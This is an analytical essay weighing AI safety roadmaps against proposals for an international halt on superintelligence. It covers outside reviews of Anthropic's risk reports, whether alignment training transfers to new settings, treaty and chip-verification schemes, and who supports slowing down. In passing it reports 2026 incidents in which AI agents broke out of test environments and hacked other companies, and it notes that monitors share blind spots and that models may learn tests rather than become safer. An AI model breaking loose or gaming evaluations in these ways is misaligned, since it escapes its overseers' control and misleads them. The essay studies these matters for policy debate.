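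Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore works on monitors that examine a model's internal activity directly. Such a monitor would probably fail for different reasons than one that reads text, so by the arithmetic above it would be more useful than a second monitor reading the same text. But nobody can yet read a model's internal workings in full. Lindsey's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work to research that should help within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. These changes may be right for today's safety problems, but they don't suggest that the understanding the *Science* paper calls for is close.

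### What happened when outsiders checked a safety argument

Anthropic's risk reports are probably the closest thing yet to the safety cases that the roadmap recommends, and METR has reviewed parts of them three times.

The February edition argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) agreed in its May review because later evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it that the model couldn't do the research in question. From the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

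In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August edition for METR. Anthropic had rated the risk as low, up from very low in February. The reviewers' best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

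This is the best recent evidence for the case for a halt. A safety argument that depends on what a model can't do gets weaker as models become more capable, so safeguards will have to improve just to keep the risk at its current level.

According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A rule triggered by a capability threshold is not much use if experts can't agree on whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic had also revised that threshold, and another for biological and chemical weapons, since its previous report. A company may have good reasons to revise its thresholds, but the roadmap would have governments set them.

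Chernobyl is a precedent for a safety rule that depended on a number operators couldn't readily see. A commenter on *Irretrievability* says that at least two people had calculated before 1986 how a reactor of the Chernobyl type could explode. The authorities thought the technical fix was too expensive, so they forbade operators to bring the reactor near that state. The control panel did not show the crucial value, so operators had to get it from a computer in another building.

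METR's reviews test a weaker arrangement than the one proposed in the *Science* paper. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Bengio and colleagues want auditors to work on site, with full access to the model from the start of its development, and governments to enforce the result. The reviews still show that outsiders can find real faults in a company's safety argument.

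Even an auditor with every legal power would need a standard to apply. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only better at the tests.

Capability rules have a better record on misuse. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues describe how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies did not wait for proof of danger, which is how the roadmap proposes such rules should work. But most of these arrangements are still voluntary.

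### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

Researchers can already partly test the halt advocates' second step by training a model in one setting and seeing how it behaves in another.

In experiments on older Claude models, described in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour then fell to about zero in a test made of fictional dilemmas, even though advising someone else is quite a different task. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

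Good behaviour can extend well beyond the training examples, further than a strict reading of the halt advocates' argument would suggest. But a company that trained on the test cases and looked only at the score would have thought it had succeeded.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy, without making the model much less capable. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents did better than 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

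That supports the idea that AI could help to align its successors, which many opponents of a halt are counting on. But Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing tests can measure, and they note that automated research may be more dangerous where people can't reliably judge the answers. People can also still switch off and retrain a model 4.7 times larger. The result counts against the claim that fixes never transfer to larger models, but it doesn't establish how far they transfer.

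In December, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training carries over and some doesn't, but it suggests that their best result was not typical. Lindsey's account comes from inside a company that would benefit from saying the opposite.

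In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued that good behaviour today does not rule out serious danger later. He considered most current language models pretty well aligned, and thought he would probably choose the values Claude 3 Opus would reach on reflection over those an average person would reach. He was still very worried about future models.

### How much can people learn from failures they survive?

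The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has given the best-known reply to Yudkowsky. He accepts that there may be a first critical try, but says Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment beforehand. He expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments and ordinary failures. Sam Marks of Anthropic adds that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods.

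The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has tried to turn this into a plan. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025), he proposes first making an AI follow instructions where a failure would do no great harm, then extending that good behaviour to cases in which the AI really could go rogue. The extension is the hard part, and halt advocates think nobody can check in advance whether it will work.

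Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied that people can learn from weaker systems, and that the question is whether they learn enough. France learned a good deal from the First World War and built the Maginot Line, which did not save it in 1940. But another commenter points out that Germany also had only one chance in 1940, and its plan worked. Having a single try does not by itself make failure likely, because the odds depend on how hard the problem is and how well people prepare.

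*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a short essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a more modest case for worry. It asks the reader to imagine building a first vehicle without ever having heard of brakes. Even a fairly easy engineering problem can kill you if you only find out what you forgot after setting off.

The hacking incidents of 2026 test how well people learn from failures. Nobody died, and the companies investigated. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. Christiano's side would expect this outcome.

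The delays are less encouraging. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins, but it missed a set of transcripts from other tests that had internet access. It noticed the gap in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, and then found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else of similar severity. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, so the monitor could have shared blind spots with the models under suspicion.

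According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, OpenAI's agents began to break loose in May and were hacking other companies by July, but OpenAI did not disclose this publicly until the end of July. A legal duty to report incidents would probably have made this public sooner. Such a duty is more useful than advocates of a halt acknowledge, at least while the failures are small enough to survive.

### Is failure nearly certain?

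Yudkowsky was this pessimistic before most of the evidence existed. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, half as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem. This was months before ChatGPT was released, so his confidence can't rest on the incidents of 2026, which he could at most count as confirmation.

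Critics of the book have focused on this confidence. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* restates the core argument as a worry about AI that becomes far more intelligent and gets far more freedom to act than it had in training, and finds the argument much weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares claim. Mechanize calls the case unfalsifiable in an essay reprinted as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. The company wants to automate work, so it has an interest in the answer.

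This complaint has some merit. If bad behaviour by today's models counts as a warning, but good behaviour is no reassurance because the models are still weak, no observation could count against the theory. But the theory's steps can be tested to some extent. If fixes kept working on each new generation of models, including on faults that nobody had trained against, the second step would become harder to believe.

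MIRI's figure requires a high probability at each of three steps. If someone builds superintelligence, everyone dies in the way MIRI describes only if alignment is still unsolved at that point, the methods developed on weaker systems fail, and people cannot undo the failure. If each of these is 80% likely, given the ones before it, the probability of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. To reach 90%, each would have to be about 97% likely on average, and no experiment so far supports a probability close to that.

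A 51% risk would still be terrible. *Book Review* is less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares, but it considers their claim probably true and building superintelligence under present conditions highly unwise. Even if MIRI's estimate is too high, the roadmaps' measures may not be good enough. Whether a halt would do better depends on whether countries could agree on one and enforce it.

On the evidence of 2026, existing safeguards would not be good enough for much more capable AI. The *Science* paper acknowledges that we don't know whether gradual work can make them good enough in time. Its plan therefore depends heavily on the power to halt, and on using it early. It recommends large safety margins because tests can miss things, but the margins also have to cover the time people take to notice a problem. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in. If the length of tasks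 that AI can complete doubles every three months, as the benchmark trend suggests, it would grow fivefold in that time.

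## Would a global halt work better?

Halt advocates want countries to stop without waiting for a regulator to notice a problem, and to restart only when someone has shown how to go on safely. Their proposals range from a one-sentence statement to a draft treaty with inspectors, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

### Four proposals compared

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates and some of the roadmaps' authors, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety described it in its newsletter. One signatory wrote in Asia Times that the statement called for a global ban, not a temporary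 pause like the one proposed in 2023. The statement is only an open letter and doesn't specify who would enforce the ban.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe how a halt might be enforced. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, restrict some AI research and track the world's AI chips.

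The AI Futures Project presents its scenario *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its "Plan A", the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the main measures are slowing research, making the labs more open and spreading power across companies and countries.

Chan and colleagues, who wrote the 2026 roadmap on an intelligence explosion, suggest much less than a global halt. They want governments to consider speed limits and pauses, and they recommend negotiating agreements against destabilising AI development and funding research on how to verify them. They also want countries to share information about incidents and make clear whether they would try to deter a rival from scaling up automated AI research.

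| Proposal | What stops | Who must agree | How to check compliance | What ends it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | Not specified | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus public support |
| Scher and colleagues | New training runs above a fixed size; research that leads towards superintelligence | The US and China first, then as many countries as possible | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews, whistleblowers | Years of success in alignment, agreement that the methods work, controls on misuse, a monitored global project |
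| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Nothing completely; research slows down | The US and Chinese governments | Openness from the labs, limits on computing power and research | The arrival of superintelligence in 2040 |
| Chan and colleagues | Nothing yet; governments prepare to slow or pause automated AI research | Single governments, or several by treaty | Auditors, oversight of data centres, tools still to be developed | Companies continue once they meet the conditions |

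The statement is vaguest about the conditions for ending a halt. It gives no figure for "broad" consensus, and while experts disagree as much as LeCun and Yudkowsky do, a temporary ban could easily become permanent. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests starting with a survey that asks American and Chinese experts what the risks are and which methods might deal with them. It predicts that the first answers will be contradictory but that views will converge as the risks become clearer.

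### How would a ban on training work?

Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models, and companies could keep developing specialised AI, for example for self-driving cars.

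Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. To find the chips that companies and governments already own, the coalition would use sales records, data on power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

The ban on research is the most controversial part, but the training limit would not last long without it. According to an estimate cited in the paper, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. The table shows what would happen at that rate, assuming an H100 performs 10^15 useful operations per second.

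| Further years of research | Operations for a model that now takes 10^24 | Time on 16 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 80 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days |

After five years, anyone with half a million dollars could legally train such a model in three days without permission. The proposal is therefore to stop the narrow set of research that makes general AI more capable. Its proponents think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to interview them and protect those who report violations.

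The paper presents its plan as sufficient if countries adopted it in late 2025. It also warns that the plan would no longer be enough once AI could do much of AI research itself, because governments would then have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that AI completed about a quarter of its research and development with only high-level supervision. A treaty signed now might already need these more invasive controls on use.

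### Would rivals cheat or race ahead?

Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage. China also fears that a slowdown would favour its rival. It has called the American companies' proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

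Halt advocates agree that one country stopping alone would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

Whether racing makes sense depends on what a leader thinks is at stake. Suppose her preferences, from best to worst, are racing while the rival halts, both halting, both racing, and halting while the rival races. Racing is then better for her whatever the rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

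Her best choice can change if there is also a 10% chance of catastrophe when anyone races. If she gives catastrophe 0 points, only slightly worse than falling behind, racing is still better. If she gives it −100, halting is better if she thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that the rival will actually halt too.

These scores are invented, and they assume that one racer is as dangerous as two. But they show why good inspections can't persuade a leader who thinks the danger is remote, as Trump does, while a leader who fears extinction needs only modest confidence in the rival. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will doesn't exist yet. They expect it to appear once leaders understand the risk, but they haven't shown that it will. In the meantime, they propose a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building, much like the measures Chan and colleagues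 suggest.

Chan and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 on how to detect cheating. In *Verifying international agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods, including security features built into chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, and whistleblower programmes. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack and colleagues, including Aaron Scher of MIRI, covers similar ground.

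Several weak detection methods can be strong in combination. If each of the six methods had only a 30% chance of detecting a secret training run, and they were independent, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would succeed. But a government that controls both the building and the staff could defeat several at once. Baker and colleagues also say that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested much of the technology. For that reason, Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips.

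In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert said that getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. It is harder in one respect, because a data centre that trains a forbidden model looks much like one that answers customers' questions. But chips give inspectors an advantage, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones and a frontier model takes thousands of them. A large secret project would probably be detectable if inspectors had real access, though getting the two governments to grant that access is the greater difficulty.

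### Would enforcement concentrate power?

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse a system that centralises computing, monitors training and tracks researchers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also point out that the US government already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of some nuclear research.

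That answer is persuasive only if superintelligence is coming fairly soon. If it isn't, the world would accept monitoring that prevents nothing. The proposed safeguards are narrow legal powers and openness, but the council would at first have just two members, the United States and China. Other powerful countries might join later, but everyone else would live under rules they had little part in making.

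Enforcing a halt could also involve force. If a country persisted, coalition members could go beyond sanctions and use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt its work. Yudkowsky was blunter in *TIME* in 2023, when he wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Even if a halt prevented one catastrophe, it could start a war over a data centre that turned out to house an ordinary cloud business. Chan and colleagues face the same problem, since they want governments to consider how they would deter a rival.

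A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement raised another possibility, which they could not find in Plan A, that the US government might take over the AI companies. The reader noted that the Defense Production Act and earlier nationalisations offer a legal basis, and doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. If the government did take over, a treaty meant to spread power could give a president control of both the companies and their inspectors.

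### What would a delay cost?

AI might speed up medical research, so a halt could lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI would prevent 5% of those deaths, a ten-year halt would lead to 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the halt would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. A 30-year halt would need a reduction of about 1.1 points.

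Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% will find this an easy decision. Narayanan and Kapoor would object, as they would to Gowers's calculation, that nobody can measure whether a policy has reduced the risk by even half a percentage point. The 5% is just as uncertain, because many new treatments would still need slow trials, and specialised medical AI could continue during the halt.

Plan A would be cheaper than a global halt if its economic model is right. In that model, the average person becomes about 200 times richer in the 2030s even with severe limits on AI progress and robot production. Few economists would accept that number, but a reader who rejects it should also expect less harm from delaying AI, since both depend on how much AI can do for the economy.

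Another worry is that hardware would pile up during a halt, causing AI to leap ahead when the halt ended. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled each year, there would be 32 times as many after a five-year halt. If algorithms also kept improving threefold a year, the first training run after the halt could effectively be almost 8,000 times as large as the last one before it. Stopping research on algorithms as well would reduce that to 32 times.

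Scher and colleagues propose ending the halt with a cautious, monitored project, which would avoid a race if the agreement lasts. If it collapses, anyone who wants to race can use the existing chips. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips, after which a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, but they decided against it to keep the benefits of existing AI. Destroying the chips would also be risky, because a hidden stock of 100,000 gives its owner a much bigger advantage when everyone else has destroyed theirs.

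### The skeptics' and ethicists' alternatives

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience is also an argument against a halt. They argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that most harm comes from how people deploy AI. If so, a ban on training regulates the wrong stage. They also think that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, for example by increasing inequality.

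The 2026 break-ins count against the claim about deployment, because the OpenAI agents that got into Hugging Face were doing an internal test, not working for customers. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that connecting a model to the internet is a kind of deployment, and that better containment would have been enough.

Scher and colleagues agree that resilience is good but doubt it will be enough. Some technologies may favour attackers permanently, and biological weapons are their main example. Others may eventually favour defenders, but only after a dangerous period in which AI can attack systems that nobody has yet secured. This is a good argument against relying on resilience alone. It doesn't show that a halt is the only way through such a period, since companies can also give defenders early access to a new model, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

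The ethicists' objections to the 2023 pause letter apply even more clearly to a ban on superintelligence. Under MIRI's draft, the developer of a program that ranks job applicants would not need approval, because training it takes far fewer than 10^22 operations. Scher and colleagues write of preserving access to "current, safe AI applications", but applicants wrongly rejected by such a program would dispute that it is safe. Interviewing and tracking researchers would also extend the kind of surveillance that ethicists oppose.

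Still, the proposals address some of the ethicists' concerns. The Future of Life Institute lists lost jobs, civil liberties and dignity among its reasons for the ban, and the condition of public support would give ordinary people a say that no roadmap offers. Scher and colleagues say governments might also refuse to lift the halt until they had dealt with unemployment and the concentration of power. An ethicist could support a halt for these reasons and still insist that it can't replace laws about the software people use today.

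### Do researchers and the public want to slow down?

In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This is evidence that unease has spread well beyond campaigners. But the figure combines two very different policies, so it gives only an upper limit on the share who want a halt. How well it represents the field depends on who was invited and how many replied, since worried researchers may be more likely to respond. The wording of the question also matters, because a researcher might support slowing down if China did the same but oppose doing it alone.

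An earlier University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers found opinion more divided. About four in ten said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said that it should, according to Tech Brew (2025). The questions differ too much to show that researchers have changed their minds.

In the October poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. The argument about China seems to matter less to voters than to the president. But people who think AI is moving too fast may want it to slow down somewhat rather than stop for decades.

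### What have partial slowdowns shown?

Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, Axios reported in July. So a leading company can pause without a law, at least briefly. The same month, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, but does not ask for a halt. It says that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow everyone down together.

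Some signatories wanted to go further. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the US government gets involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said survival depends on coordinating to slow down. Altman was more tentative, saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to protect itself against new capabilities.

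By September, executives and researchers were urging governments and rivals to restrain the whole field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called racing ahead at all costs "absurd" for anyone who takes the stakes seriously, although his company was still in the race.

At the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they favoured a slower pace of AI development, but they worried about whether an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

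A limit for the whole field also needs something to measure. MIRI's count of training operations is practical because inspectors can apply it before anyone trains the model, but it measures the computation used in training, not the capabilities that result. Chan and colleagues suggest a speed limit on capabilities themselves, so labs and governments would first have to agree on how to measure those. Either limit could slow the labs for a while if they all accepted it, but governments couldn't use either one to determine when it was safe to let the labs continue.

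## What have the authors changed under criticism?

Since October 2023, the scientists behind the roadmaps have rewritten their first paper and let some of their critics work on later documents. Several have also publicly supported a prohibition on superintelligence. The authors rarely say why they changed something, so it is unclear how much of this was a concession to critics. A change that pleases a critic may have another cause, such as a journal's editors or a new kind of accident.

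### Two versions of the same paper

Bengio and colleagues released their paper in October 2023 and published a version in *Science* seven months later. The table lists the differences that matter most to the critics.

| Subject | October 2023 | May 2024 | Critics likely to welcome the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prospects of research | Breakthroughs are needed; nothing on what happens if they come too late | Technical work may not succeed in time, and extreme measures would be needed if safety stays too difficult | Halt advocates |
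| Power to stop | "Pause development" | Halt development and deployment | Halt advocates |
| Proof of safety | Regulators test systems for dangerous abilities before release | Developers must also argue that a system is safe enough | Halt advocates |
| Strictness of rules | Standards depend on what a model can do | Rules tighten at capability milestones and relax if progress slows | Skeptics |
| Research areas | Five, none about bias | Nine, including bias and resilience to misuse | Ethicists and skeptics |
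| Liability | Harm that developers could foresee and prevent | Also foreseeable harm from releasing a system whose behaviour they can't predict | Ethicists |

Between October and May, the scientists replaced "pause" with "halt", but in both versions the stop lasts until adequate protections are ready, with no time limit. The admission that research might not succeed in time is a more important change. In October, the scientists wrote that they would not know how to make advanced autonomous AI safe if someone built it that day, but they presented this as a reason to do more research. By May, they had also said what should happen if the research failed.

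The rule that relaxes if progress slows addresses skeptics' fear of permanent restrictions based on a wrong forecast. If AI stalls, companies never reach the milestones and avoid most of the burden. The rule doesn't help skeptics who expect capabilities to keep rising without becoming dangerous, because the restrictions would tighten anyway.

Neither version credits these changes to critics. The editors and reviewers at *Science* may have asked for some of them. Governments had also begun to set up AI safety institutes in the meantime, which gave the authors more concrete institutions to write about. The new research area on bias is the change most likely to be a response to criticism, since its wording about the many populations AI will affect is close to the ethicists' own. But the "Stochastic Parrots" authors had made their complaint in March 2023, so if it had persuaded the scientists,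 the item would probably have appeared in the October version.

Bengio and colleagues also knew of the ethicists. They cite *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a proposal by Mitchell, Gebru and others for documenting what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people.

The scientists left a good deal alone, including the one-third demand, the lighter treatment of small models and the short paragraph on present harms.

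### What happened to these ideas later?

Resilience has gained prominence more clearly than any other topic. It was one of nine research areas in the *Science* paper. In the first Singapore Consensus, Song and colleagues gave it the last subsection of their chapter on control, and in the 2026 update it became one of four main areas. Bengio and colleagues attribute the promotion to growing misuse and malfunctions. Skeptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who made resilience the centre of their policy advice in 2025, may have helped, but the idea was in the *Science* paper about a year before their essay.

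The two Singapore documents also justify safety research differently. In 2025, Song and colleagues wrote that a trusted ecosystem would leave "maximal space for innovation while avoiding backlash". The 2026 authors still say that worries about reliability hold back adoption, but they add that standards and policy must close the gap between what is technically possible and what developers do. That is closer to the ethicists' position, since Data & Society had asked for enforceable rules three years earlier.

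The 2026 safety report dropped the section on bias, against the ethicists' wishes. Bengio writes in his foreword that he and his colleagues narrowed the subject "following extensive consultation", so outside advice did change the document.

The intelligence explosion paper drops the 2023 proposal's demand that a third of research budgets go to safety. Chan and colleagues suggest that if companies lack the incentive to work on safety, governments could offer tax breaks, computing power, prizes or promises to buy the results. Taxpayers might therefore pay for work that companies would have paid for much of themselves under the 2023 proposal. Critics who suspect regulatory capture could fairly ask whether the paper's company authors influenced this change, although subsidies are also a normal way to pay for research that benefits everyone.

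The 2026 paper goes much further on power than its predecessor. In 2023, the scientists mentioned in a sentence that AI controlled by a few powerful actors could worsen global inequities. Chan and colleagues treat the erosion of checks on power as one of three main dangers. For example, a state might turn a small military lead into a decisive one, or people with secret access to the best systems might use them to manipulate key decision-makers. A would-be autocrat also needs fewer people to cooperate if AI does the work of officials and soldiers. Chan and colleagues suggest publishing key information about the AI that governments use and requiring such systems to follow the law. Ethicists have worried about concentrated power for years, but they usually write about employers, police forces and technology companies rather than coups.

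The same authors acknowledge the skeptics' main argument, that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. When they list the weaknesses of today's systems, they also cite a study of AI agents' reliability by a team that includes Kapoor and Narayanan. These are fair concessions, but the authors think the remaining possibility of severe harm is reason enough to prepare.

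### Which critics worked on the documents?

| Person | Position in the debate | Document | Role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sayash Kapoor | Skeptic | Safety report, 2026 | Member of the writing group |
| Arvind Narayanan | Skeptic | Safety report, 2026 | Senior adviser |
| Alondra Nelson | Critic of narrow safety research | Safety report, 2026 | Senior adviser |
| Rumman Chowdhury, Humane Intelligence | Specialist in AI ethics | Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 | Contributor |
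| Malo Bourgon, head of MIRI | Halt advocate | Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Contributor |
| Mathias Kirk Bonde, ControlAI | Halt advocate | Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Contributor |
| Sophie Toura, ControlAI | Halt advocate | Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Contributor |

Kapoor was the most directly involved in the safety report, as one of more than 30 people on the writing team. Narayanan and Nelson were senior advisers, who reviewed a consolidated draft, and the writing team adopted their comments "where appropriate". Bengio and colleagues state that Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility for the report. Narayanan and Nelson could therefore object to a passage but not remove it. All three had also contributed to the 2025 edition, so they weren't brought in to answer complaints about it. The later edition dropped the section on bias despite Nelson's involvement.

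None of the three is committed to the report's conclusions, and their best-known criticisms are of other work. Nelson and Lazar wrote their article on AI safety research in 2023, before either edition of the report existed. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay criticizes the idea of superintelligence and the policies built on it, while the safety report recommends no policy. These texts suggest where the three probably still disagree with Bengio, but not what they would change in the 2026 report.

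Contributors had even less control in Singapore. A planning committee of eight drafted the first Consensus from existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It sent the draft to everyone at the conference and revised it over several rounds of comments. Song and colleagues list Chowdhury and Bourgon as co-authors, but neither belonged to the planning committee or the smaller group that coordinated the writing.

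The committee wanted points of broad consensus, which limited what a critic could achieve. Bourgon could press for better research on loss of control because nearly everyone there would accept it. A proposal to stop building more capable AI would not have won broad consensus however well he argued for it, and the organisers had also excluded policy research. His institute gave its own answer the same year in the treaty proposal from Scher and colleagues, which goes far beyond anything in the Consensus. This is not a contradiction, because the contributors to the Consensus spoke only for themselves.

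Chowdhury, who once led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, also contributed to the 2026 update. That edition adds priorities on child safety and mental health. Its authors explain these by the growth in incidents, and the document does not connect them to her or any other contributor.

### Who now supports a prohibition?

At least five of the 2023 paper's 24 authors signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, which asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists Bengio, Hinton, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell among the notable signatories. The fifth is Yuval Noah Harari. At one count, the institute's statement had 71,390 signatures, about 5,000 of them from a parallel petition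 by the campaign group Ekō.

The signatories disagree about what they signed. In comments released by the Future of Life Institute, Russell said, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers say could cause extinction. Harari said superintelligence was "completely unnecessary" and controllable AI tools could deliver the benefits. Neither comment fits well with the view of the signatory in Asia Times, who saw a global ban.

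In his comment, Bengio said that scientists must work out how to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people", and that the public should have a much stronger say. He didn't use the word "ban". Like Russell, he described what should come before superintelligence and left open the possibility of building it.

Even on Russell's mild reading, the statement goes beyond the 2023 paper. It would bar everyone from developing superintelligence until the conditions are met, while the paper would let companies continue until a regulator finds worrying capabilities. The statement's demand for public support is also new, since a company could meet every safety requirement in the paper even if most people opposed what it was building.

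It is less clear how many of the five changed their minds. Bengio, Russell and Harari had signed the pause letter in March 2023, so they were willing to call for a stop before they wrote the first roadmap. Hinton had not signed it, but he was still at Google at the time. None of the comments they released with the statement mentions MIRI or any other critic of the roadmaps.

David Krueger, another co-author of the 2023 paper, has changed his position the most. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he learned about deep learning from Hinton's online lectures in 2012, went to Montreal to study under Bengio, and was already worried about extinction. His remedy has since changed. He helped set up the British government's AI safety institute, but has since described many of the methods as "silly" and "BS", according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*.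 Staff of that institute now serve on the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report.

In *AI is not inevitable*, Krueger announced Evitable, an organisation that aims to end the race to superintelligence by informing and organising the public. It supports an indefinite international moratorium on AI development. He argues that nobody should gamble everyone's life on AI progress stalling, and that the barriers to stopping are political, not technical. When researchers asked him in January how societies could become more resilient to AI, he answered with an essay, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026), which put preventing extinction ahead of all other work on resilience. Six months later, his former co-authors in Singapore made resilience a pillar of their agenda.

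### How far have the roadmaps moved towards slowing down?

No roadmap has called for the prohibition that the five signatories support. The 2026 Singapore Consensus doesn't ask anyone to stop, even though Bengio, Russell and Yao sit on its 14-member steering committee with Tegmark, whose institute organised the statement. Bengio and Hinton also co-wrote the intelligence explosion paper, which goes further than the 2023 paper in some respects and less far in others.

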